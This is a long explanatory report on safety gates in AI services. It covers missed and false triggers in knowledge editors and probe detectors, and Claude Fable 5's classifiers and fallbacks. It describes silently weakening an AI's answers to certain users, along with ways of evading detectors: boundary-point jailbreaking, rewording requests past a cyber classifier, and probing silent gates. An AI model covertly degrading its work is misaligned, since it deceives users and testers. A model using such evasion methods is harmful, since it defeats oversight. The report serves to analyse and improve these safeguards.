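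The single threshold switches six times in eight tokens, while each of the other rules switches twice. If the server recomputed a 10,000-token conversation at every switch, it would process 60,000 tokens to write eight under the single threshold. Keeping a separate cache for each path would avoid most of that work but use more memory. Mixing both paths in one cache would also avoid it, but the cached entries would alternate between the two sets of weights.

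Both remedies have drawbacks. With two thresholds, the adapter stays on for scores between 0.40 and 0.50 even if the triggering passage has ended, so it affects more ordinary text. With the dwell time, the gate stays off at token 6 despite the score of 0.52, because it has only just switched off. For a safety adapter, a developer could apply the dwell time only to switching off, so the gate can still switch on at any token. The running average of scores described earlier also reduces flicker, but it delays the first switch.

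Many systems, including CAST, CLEAR and FiLoRA, avoid flicker by deciding once per answer. Anthropic's server-side fallback keeps the conversation on the fallback model after a switch, which is more like a very long dwell time.

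## Why do triggers miss inputs they were meant to catch?

A trigger can miss an input because its threshold is too high, but many misses happen because the input differs from the examples developers used to build the detector. The input may use other words or another language, or the topic may be spread over several turns or buried in a long document. A missed input looks ordinary in the log, and so does its score, so developers usually find misses only by testing for them.

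### Rewording

The best measurements of this problem come from knowledge editing, in which researchers correct single facts in a trained model without fully retraining it. If an edit makes the model answer "Who is the UK PM?" with "Boris Johnson", the model should give the same answer however the question is worded, and its answers to unrelated questions should not change.

Researchers score an edit in three ways. Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the original wording. Generality is how often it gives the new answer to rewordings, and locality is how often its output on unrelated inputs stays the same. A missed trigger usually lowers generality, and an unintended activation usually lowers locality. Like refusal rates, these scores only roughly indicate the detector's own errors.

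*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, an early gated editor that stores each edit as text. An edit's scope is the set of inputs whose answers it should change. For every new input, a classifier estimates the probability that the input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second model answers using the input and the matching edit. Otherwise the base model answers.

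With ten edits stored, SERAC correctly answered 98.6% of reworded questions and changed only 0.9% of its answers to unrelated questions. A harder test added questions whose answers follow from an edit but aren't stated in it. For example, after an edit to a warship's class, the system had to answer "false" when asked whether the ship belonged to a different class. On this test, SERAC's success rate fell to 91.3%, and it changed 2.8% of its answers to unrelated questions.

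Most of the new errors were missed triggers. The classifier recognised 98.5% of the easy inputs within an edit's scope but only 85.5% of the hard ones, while the second model answered 98.7% of the hard ones correctly. The standard classifier turned the edit and the input into separate lists of numbers and measured the distance between them. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced it with a slower classifier that read the two texts together, success on the harder test rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, and unwanted changes fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

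### GRACE and the choice of radius

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, used a distance rule instead of a trained classifier. When a model gets a question wrong, GRACE saves the hidden state at one layer as a "key". It then trains a replacement hidden state that leads to the right answer, and gives the key a radius, ε. For a new input with hidden state h, whose nearest key is k, the rule is:

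use the replacement if ‖h − k‖ < ε

The left-hand side is the distance between the two hidden states. Outside the radius, the model runs unchanged.

The rule works well if rewordings lie closer to the key than unrelated inputs do, but often they don't. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, found that prompts with many words in common tend to have similar hidden states even if they mean different things. If the edited prompt is "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", then "The twin city of Portsmouth is" may lie closer to it than "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". Here is the problem with invented distances:

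| Prompt | Should the edit apply? | Distance from the key |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's twin city is | Yes | 0.8 |
| The twin city of Portsmouth is | No | 1.5 |
| Pittsburgh is a twin city of | Yes | 2.4 |
| The capital of Peru is | No | 4.0 |

A radius of 1 leaves both unrelated prompts alone but misses one of the two rewordings. A radius of 3 catches both rewordings but also applies Pittsburgh's twin city to Portsmouth. A radius of 2 makes both mistakes, and no radius gets all four prompts right.

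The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Like lowering a threshold, widening the radius catches at least as many rewordings, but also at least as many unrelated inputs. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. In one experiment on a small question-answering model, they started with a radius of 0.1, made edits from some rewordings of each question, and held back others. By the end, 60% of the held-back rewordings fell within the radius of some key, but GRACE needed 547 keys to achieve this.

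GRACE also adjusts its radii as edits arrive. If a new edit lies close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens the existing key's radius. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Two such keys that are 2 apart would each get a radius of 1, even if the starting radius had been 500.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, saw the effect of this rule on Llama 2, a model that predicts one token at a time. They made 15 edits in a row with starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, and in every case the radii shrank so much that the rewordings fell outside them. They suggest a second cause. GRACE compares hidden states at the last token of the prompt, and in such a model that hidden state may be a poor summary of what the whole prompt means.

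### WISE and its router

Wang and colleagues designed WISE to avoid this trade-off. It copies one weight matrix, W, and makes all edits in the copy, W′, which they call the side memory. The original matrix is the main memory. A router chooses between them by measuring how much the side memory would change the layer's output:

score = ‖a(W′ − W)‖

During training, a penalty pushes the scores of edited questions above 20 and those of unrelated text below 5. The threshold is the lowest score that any edited question received. If three edits scored 31, 24 and 22, the threshold would be 22. A rewording of one of those questions that scored 19 would fall below the threshold, so it would go to the main memory and get the old answer.

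The table shows results for Llama 2 after 1,000 edits, as percentages. DEFER is a simplified version of SERAC, with a much smaller classifier and second model, so its poor scores are weak evidence of how well SERAC would do.

| Method | Original wording (reliability) | Rewordings (generality) | Unrelated inputs unchanged (locality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFER | 3 | 3 | 74 |
| GRACE | 93 | 8 | 100 |
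| WISE, without the router's training penalty | 84 | 79 | 72 |
| WISE | 77 | 72 | 100 |

GRACE left answers to unrelated inputs unchanged, but it almost never gave the new answer to a reworded question. WISE did far better on reworded questions, but there was still a trade-off, as its training penalty raised locality (leaving unrelated answers unchanged) by 28 points and lowered generality (giving the new answer to reworded questions) by 7.

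Missed triggers probably explain only a small part of WISE's failures on rewordings, because it failed nearly as often on the original wording. In one case, the edit named Aki Kaurismäki as the architect of a town hall, and the model answered "Wime Kaurismäki" to both the original question and the reworded one. The router had apparently selected the side memory, which had learned the name incorrectly.

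The perfect locality score also comes from an easy test. The edits concerned facts such as which continent Berkner Island is on, while the unrelated inputs included a question about who wins football's golden boot in a tie. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the unrelated questions in this dataset don't resemble the edits in wording or meaning. A detector can therefore score 100% on them and still confuse similar names such as Pittsburgh and Portsmouth.

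### What later tests found

Later tests have reproduced GRACE's weakness on rewordings more consistently than WISE's success. *One for All* (2025) tested both editors in four settings, and *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) tested GRACE in three. The table gives the range of scores as percentages.

| Editor and year of re-test | Original wording | Rewordings | Unrelated inputs unchanged |
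|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, 2025 | 98–100 | 0–3 | 99–100 |
| GRACE, 2026 | 6–36 | 0.3–24 | 100 |
| WISE, 2025 | 33–58 | 4–46 | 9–99 |

The two tests of GRACE gave very different scores on the original wording of edits. An edit's original wording should lie at distance zero from its own key, so something other than the radius probably caused the low scores in 2026. WISE's results varied so much that its trade-off between handling rewordings and leaving unrelated inputs alone is hard to see. It did worst on both in the same two settings.

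*Knowledge Updating?* (2025) found that WISE protected unrelated answers well on the dataset Wang and colleagues had used, but less well on one with many prompts that are similar in meaning and concern different facts. The golden-boot question could not reveal this weakness. GRACE had perfect or near-perfect locality, meaning that it left unrelated answers unchanged, on both datasets, but again generalised poorly. *MultiMedEdit* (2025), which tested edits to answers about medical images, also reports near-perfect locality for both editors. However, their success on the edits themselves varied unpredictably as the number of edits grew, and GRACE's collapsed after peaking at 750 edits.

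The lowest scores come from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), which tested editors under conditions closer to ordinary use. GRACE and WISE both scored below 5% on original wordings and on rewordings. The edited models often gave the correct answer and then went on to write something false, so these scores are mostly not evidence of missed triggers.

Rizwan and colleagues' editor, PENME, changes the distances by passing each hidden state through a small network, which they trained to move rewordings closer to the edit and push lookalike prompts away. They report strong results on both generality and locality, which is possible because PENME can change which prompts are closest to the edit, whereas a new radius only changes the cutoff. However, PENME needs examples of rewordings and lookalikes for training, while GRACE needs only the question that the model got wrong.

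New rewordings tended to lie farther from the edit than the average training rewording, and new unrelated prompts tended to lie closer than the nearest unrelated prompt in training. PENME therefore sets each radius slightly beyond the farthest training rewording. A radius set exactly at that distance would miss some new rewordings, but widening it would leave less room before it caught unrelated prompts than the training data suggested.

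### Another language

A trigger can miss a translated request because a translation can keep the whole meaning of the original without sharing any of its words. A text classifier trained only on English may never have seen the words it needs to recognize. A probe has a better chance of catching the request if the model represents the same idea similarly in both languages, but the probe's training does not guarantee this similarity.

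The evidence described so far does not show how large the effect is. Canesse and colleagues included translations among the variants in their test of refusal steering, but they reported refusal rates that combine several kinds of prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack detectors on nine kinds of data that differ in length, number of turns and disguise, but none tests other languages. A developer whose users write in many languages would have to measure recall in each one.

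### Long documents and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues measured the other two causes. They trained most of their probes only on short material, then placed harmful requests in very long prompts that were mostly code. Similar prompts without a harmful request averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also wrote conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. All the figures below are percentages, and the first three result columns show how often each detector missed an attack.

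| Detector | Missed: short prompts | Missed: long prompts | Missed: several turns | False alarms: long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Probe, running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 |
| Probe, learned weighting of tokens | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 82.1 |
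| Probe, highest-scoring short window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in long prompts. Suppose each token in a 100-token harmful passage scores 8, and every other token scores −1. The average is 3.5 in a 200-token prompt and −0.91 in a 10,000-token prompt, so a detector with a threshold of 0 would catch the passage in the shorter prompt but miss it in the longer one.

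Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives a long document many more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the detector 59% of the time. This may partly explain why one probe in the table caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82.1% of ordinary long prompts. The short window worked better because one stray token affects a whole window's score less.

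Missed attacks in conversations were harder to fix. The short-window probe missed about three times as many attacks spread over several turns as attacks in short prompts, even though the probes' training data already included multi-turn attacks. Each message may look harmless alone, so the detector has to combine evidence across messages. Harmless conversations between security professionals can also develop in much the same way as attacks. The running-average probe missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash balanced the two errors much better, missing 13.5% of the attacks and flagging 19.7% of the harmless conversations, but it cost far more to run.

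A gate can also miss inputs because it runs only on the first message and keeps that result for the whole conversation. If the topic first comes up in the fifth message, the gate will miss it even with a perfect detector.

### Training data that is too narrow

Each of these causes involves inputs unlike the detector's training data. Adding the missing kind of data can greatly reduce misses. Training on long prompts cut one probe's miss rate on them from 87.9% to 1.3%, although Kramár and colleagues report that it made training 22 times as expensive.

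Developers can't list every kind of input in advance, and a trigger's success on one unfamiliar kind does not predict its success on another. Two of the test sets contained disguised attacks that were absent from the training data. The short-window probe missed only 2.4% of the attacks in the first set, which used publicly known disguises, but 42.5% of those in the second, which used newly written ones. The averaging probe missed 70.5% and 47.6%, respectively.

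### How misses add up

Even a low miss rate matters if an input gets many chances. If a detector has recall r and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one miss in n attempts is

1 − rⁿ

At 99% recall and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Recall | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
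| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Real errors are not independent. A detector without randomness gives the same text the same score every time, and a rewording that lies outside GRACE's radius stays outside it until the radius changes. If someone sent one randomly chosen triggering input 100 times to such a detector with 99% recall, the chance of at least one miss would be 1%, compared with 63% if errors were independent. In that 1% of cases, though, the detector would miss all 100 attempts. The average is one miss per hundred attempts either way, but dependence concentrates the misses on fewer inputs.

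A detector with high overall recall can still miss triggers more often in some kinds of input than in others. Suppose it catches every trigger in 90% of traffic but only 90% of triggers in the rest, for example because the rest is in another language. If triggers are equally common in both parts, overall recall is still 99%. Most users will never see a miss, but a user who always writes in the weaker language has a better than 99.9% chance of at least one miss in 100 triggers, if errors within that language are independent. Average recall on a test set is also a poor guide when people deliberately search for inputs that the detector misses.

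Correlated errors do more harm when a developer relies on a second detector to catch what the first one misses. On the newly written disguises, the short-window probe missed 42.5% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. If their errors were independent, only 8.8% of attacks would get past both. If the probe also missed every attack that Gemini missed, 20.7% would get past both, and adding the probe would catch nothing new.

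## Why do triggers fire on ordinary inputs, and what does that cost?

When the inputs to be detected are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 950 of the harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary ones, so only 8.7% of the requests it flags are harmful.

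| False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Ordinary requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | About 100 | 90% |

Better recall hardly raises the share of correct flags, which would reach only 9.1% if the first detector caught all 1,000 harmful requests. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of traffic that is harmful, which here is one in a thousand.

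A second check is one way to reduce false alarms. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial on real traffic, the second stage cleared more than 99% of the requests that the probe had marked as suspicious. About 500 requests per million were still flagged, so if fewer than 250 per million were harmful, most of those flags were false alarms.

### One request or a whole session

People who use these services notice how often a session is interrupted, and a session may contain many checks. False alarms add up in the same way as misses. With independent errors and a false-positive rate f per check, the chance of at least one in n checks is

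1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a session with 50 checks has a 4.9% chance of at least one. An AI agent that reads files and runs commands for an afternoon might go through 500 checks, which raises the chance to 39%.

In practice, false triggers cluster, as missed triggers do. Someone who spends a session on virology may set off the detector with every message, while someone preparing a tax return never does.

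Some of the apparent improvement from Anthropic's first-generation filter to its newer system may come from a change of unit. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports the older filter's 0.38% from a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the newer system's 0.05% is a share of queries. If the older figure counts whole conversations and a typical conversation has seven or eight queries, independent errors at 0.05% per query would also affect about 0.38% of conversations.

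### What Anthropic has reported about Fable

The launch figure for Claude Fable 5 was a fallback in under 5% of sessions. That would correspond to roughly 0.1% of checks if sessions averaged 50 checks, and 0.5% if they averaged 10. The figure also includes requests that the classifiers were right to catch.

An average this low can hide a subject in which the model is almost unusable. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back, the overall rate would still be under 5%. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many harmless requests would go to a weaker model.

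Complaints began within hours. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. *The Register* collected bug reports in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. One user said that almost every session switched to Opus 4.8, even when the only message was "hello!". Another could not get help editing a security architect's résumé. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". These reports are consistent with the 5% figure, because a large service can produce many such complaints even at a low average rate.

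Anthropic has since changed the classifiers several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging; no figure |
| August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |
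| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than 5.1: 60% fewer for cybersecurity, 40% fewer for biology |

The July change shows that fixing a missed trigger can create false alarms. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities, and their report led to US export controls that took the model offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests from programmers.

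In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier rather than only moving its threshold. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed content from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in more detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it used the rules to produce new training data. Retraining changes the scores themselves, so it can remove false alarms without letting through a matching number of dangerous requests. Anthropic says the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use biology research (work that could help or harm people). False alarms fell mostly on everyday health questions, biology lessons and clinical work.

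Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the same 85% for biology and medicine at the release of Fable 5.1, so this may be the August improvement rather than a further one. If it is, and if usage stayed similar, 100 biology fallbacks at launch would have become 15 in August and 9 with Fable 5.2. In the November figures, which Help Net Security reported from Anthropic's early testing, blocks fell by 55% overall. If cybersecurity and biology accounted for nearly all blocks, this means that cybersecurity made up roughly three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1.

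All these figures come from Anthropic, and they count all blocks, not just mistaken ones. A classifier that had become worse at catching attacks would also block less. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1, but a drop in blocks can't confirm that. Anthropic also hasn't published the starting count for these percentages, so nobody can convert them into a false-positive rate.

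### A small outside test

There is one small, unreviewed outside measurement. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test of 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 in each of eight subjects. The tester sent each question separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's classifiers blocked 43.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
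| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tester chose half the subjects from biology, chemistry and medicine. The tester also used the first 15 questions of each subject instead of a random sample, and Anthropic has since changed the classifiers. With so few questions, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance. The difference between the life sciences and the three unrelated subjects is much too large to be chance, and it fits Anthropic's description of the launch settings.

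Whether those 15 biology blocks were errors depends on the trigger. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. If the trigger was "help with biological weapons", the block was an unintended activation. If it was "biology", the detector worked as Anthropic specified, and any fault was in choosing so broad a trigger. A developer can fix the first problem with a better detector, but the second also requires a narrower definition.

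### OpenAI's misflagged Codex users

Less is publicly documented about GPT-5.3-Codex. On February 12, 2026, a subscriber noticed that the model had become slower and felt different, turned on logging, and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. The subscriber posted the log on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A commenter in the thread reported that the rerouting returned even after identity verification.

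A fault at OpenAI reportedly caused its system to mistakenly flag some users for cyber abuse, and OpenAI appears to have fixed it. OpenAI expected its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that they might flag legitimate work, but its description of them does not include the number of users affected.

Complaints continued after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) lists reports from OpenAI's public bug tracker, including one from a user reorganising their own program's interface and another from a user preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. Vaughan blames features such as login code and browser cookies, which resemble material used in attacks. That is a reasonable guess, but Vaughan had no access to the classifier, and we can't tell from the reports how common false alarms were.

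### Topic words and unseen context

If its training examples allow it, a detector can come to rely on words like "protein", which indicate the subject of a request but almost nothing about its purpose. Suppose every harmful example mentions pathogens or toxins, and the harmless examples are recipes and travel plans. The detector can then separate the two groups perfectly by subject, so it doesn't need to learn a subtler distinction. Anthropic's detailed list of harmless biology uses addresses this problem by adding harmless examples on the same subject.

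More training data will not settle every case, because a detector that sees only the text has to treat identical requests alike, whatever the senders intend. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A legitimate researcher and someone planning harm could send identical requests about such work.

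A false alarm can also come from text the user never typed, since Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads. IlSoftware.it reported that observers at launch suspected the system of checking past conversations and user profiles as well as the latest message. Anthropic's help page partly supports this, since it lists memory, but not profiles, among the things checked. Text the user didn't type could explain why "hello!" led to a switch, but the user who reported it said the session contained no files or tool results, so the cause remains unclear.

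Many false alarms are intentional. To let through only requests that look clearly safe, Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire on some that are probably harmless. It calls this range of probably harmless requests the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that cybersecurity requests trigger fallback less often in the less dangerous Opus 5.

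The margin also gives some protection against attackers. An attacker who gets a request slightly past the boundary may reach only the harmless material just inside it. Anthropic considers the Amazon bypass an example, because the weaker models it tested could find the same vulnerabilities.

### What a mistaken switch costs

The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on what happens next. Here is a rough comparison for a model that answers 72 of 100 legal questions correctly, with a detector that wrongly flags 9 of them:

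| What happens to the nine flagged questions | Expected correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the gate stays off | 72.0 |
| The system blocks them | 65.5 |
| A weaker model answers, with 65% accuracy | 71.4 |
| An unsuitable adapter alters the answers, with 45% accuracy | 69.6 |

The 72% and 45% are close to Hou and Wang's results for legal reasoning with and without an adapter trained on news, and the 65% is invented. An adapter that interferes less might do no harm when triggered by mistake. An adapter that makes the model refuse would do as much harm as blocking the input.

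Fable's results show the same pattern. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that its classifiers refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In several independent tests, Fable ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures.

For a single question, a capable fallback model prevents most of the harm from a false alarm. Over a conversation the harm can build up, because the fallback model normally keeps answering after the switch. If a false alarm occurs at the third of thirty messages, the weaker fallback model writes 28 of the answers.

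A person at the screen can at least see a block and reword the request or go elsewhere, but in an automated job a block may stop everything. In the MMLU test, each block appeared in Claude Code as an error, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared among several agents. When Anthropic's classifiers stop an answer midway, the customer also pays for the input and the part already written.

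The harm from a false positive is hardest to measure when the trigger alters the answer, because a user who doesn't know about the alteration can't report it as a mistake. Anthropic originally planned to weaken some of Fable's answers about AI development without notice. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it argued that hidden safeguards could be narrow enough to produce "very few false positives".

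A false trigger can affect more people when a system assesses accounts rather than individual requests. If a customer of OpenAI's specialist cybersecurity models has not given each of its users a separate identifier, one person's requests can cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily.

False alarms also change how people behave. The founder of a company that routes requests among AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He profits when customers use several models, so his account calls for some caution. Vaughan advises programmers to stop asking Codex to "find vulnerabilities" and to say instead that they want to fix weaknesses before a release. This advice is untested. If it works, it also shows attackers how to get past the detector.

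### Should a developer accept many false alarms at launch?

The case for doing so begins with the difference in stakes. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed trigger. Flagging a request is worthwhile if its probability of being harmful is greater than

F / (F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. This policy can be right even though almost all its flags may be wrong. In the opening example, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate made 10.5 false alarms for every harmful request it caught. That is worthwhile if catching one request prevents a serious attack and each false alarm means a slightly worse answer from Opus 4.8.

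Anthropic also argues that waiting for a precise biology classifier, which wasn't ready in June, would have delayed Fable for everybody by weeks or months. A broad classifier let programmers and lawyers use the model in the meantime. Real use also helps a developer find false alarms, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for keeping Fable traffic for 30 days.

Critics can reply that M is often much smaller than the argument assumes, because blocking a request prevents harm only if the user can't get equivalent help elsewhere. Fable had produced one working demonstration of an attack, and when Anthropic ran tests after the Amazon report, every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier, which gave programmers more false alarms. The government's restrictions may have left the company little choice,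 but blocking that particular technique probably improved security only slightly.

False triggers also mainly affect a few groups of users. Anthropic tells people doing routine cybersecurity work with Fable 5 and 5.1 on its help page to expect high fallback rates. Biologists could use the model even less, although Anthropic considers biology and medicine the field where AI could do the most good. An average over all sessions gives these users very little weight.

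Anthropic's argument from time is stronger than its other argument because it doesn't require an estimate of M. It holds for people who don't ask about the blocked subjects, since they got a better model sooner and lost little. For people who do, the broad classifier was itself a delay, so whether it was justified depends on how quickly the developer narrows it or gives trusted users another way in. Anthropic did both to some extent. People with everyday health questions mostly had to wait two months. In November, Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* directed affected research teams to a verification programme for adjusted safeguards.

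## Should users be told when the switch has happened?

The best-documented silent intervention in a public AI service began in June 2026, when Anthropic released a model that gave weaker answers to certain requests without telling users. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the model's documentation, and within two days it apologised and said it would make the switch visible.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

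Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a launch post and a 319-page system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The launch post listed three subjects that would trigger a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). Section 1.5 of the card added a fourth trigger, requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines or on chips for machine learning.

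Fable itself would answer those requests, but less effectively. The methods included prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes low-rank adapters. According to the card, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, as did Interconnects in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

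Anthropic worried that Fable would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also hold back the people most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent a proportional share of traffic, about 0.1%, roughly 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. The true share was probably lower, because AI companies probably send much more traffic than average, but the limit still affected them substantially.

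The reaction was fast and mostly hostile. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) separates two complaints that many critics treated as one. The first is that Anthropic withheld its best model from AI research, and the second is that it did so silently. Howard objected to the withholding. Some people who followed the release closely saw nothing wrong with that, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* calls Anthropic's reasons for it fully legitimate.

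On June 10, Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change under June 11. Anthropic agreed only to make the restriction visible; as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, the restriction itself stayed.

According to the revised card, early prototypes of the hidden limit caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase those signs. That is reassuring about distress, but users cannot tell from it how good the weakened answers were or whether only answers on the intended subject were weakened.

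### The case for silence

Anthropic's main argument for a hidden safeguard, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that it can be more precise. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, which is one reason for the wide safety margin described earlier. A hidden safeguard can use a narrower margin, so it flags fewer innocent people. Anthropic could also build it faster.

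The published figures give this some support. The safeguard was estimated to affect 0.03% of traffic, so even if every intervention had been a mistake, there would have been only 3 false alarms in 10,000 requests. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, its spokesperson warned of more false positives. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* soon reported a fallback while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. But Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much keeping the safeguard silent improved its precision.

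Counting false alarms also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A user who isn't told about the switch may build on a bad answer for weeks, so a gate that switches without telling users could do more harm than one that tells them, even with a tenth as many false alarms.

Not telling users about the switch also makes it harder for attackers to learn whether a prompt was flagged. The UK AI Security Institute developed a method called boundary-point jailbreaking, which repeatedly alters a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. With a notice, the attacker learns this after one attempt, but without one, the attacker has to infer it from the quality of the answers, which varies anyway. Suppose Fable solves a task 60% of the time normally and 40% of the time when weakened. An attacker would need about 95 attempts with each of two prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the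 difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the weakened rate were 55%, the attacker would need about 1,500 attempts with each prompt.

Hiding the switch helps less when the attacker can easily check the work. Someone who asks for faster training code, for example, can run it and measure the speed. One commenter on the essay argued that Chinese developers would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another replied that people who have never seen Fable's full-strength work would have nothing to compare it with. Both are plausible, and two days of use produced no evidence to show which is right.

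A visible restriction may be enough for Anthropic's purpose. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable to speed up their own models. His comment, which The Next Web reported on June 12, after Anthropic had abandoned silent switching, was a prediction rather than a measurement.

### The case against silence

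If users aren't told about the switch, they can't report false alarms. Anthropic could review flagged requests itself, but a reviewer may not be able to tell whether training code came from a competitor or a student. Users can complain about errors by Fable's biology classifier, which is visible, but silent errors produce no complaints, so Anthropic has less reason to fix them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the scope of a silent gate could gradually widen, because outsiders would notice at most a general decline in quality.

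Silent switching also makes test results misleading. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. During the test, visible safeguards sent some tasks to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable handled itself, 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If the switch had been silent, an outside tester would have seen only the overall figure.

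Anthropic can still make such comparisons because it can run the model with the safeguards off. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, it reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Outside researchers can't turn the safeguards off, so if Fable silently wrote poor code for a new training method, they might conclude that the method did not work and publish that.

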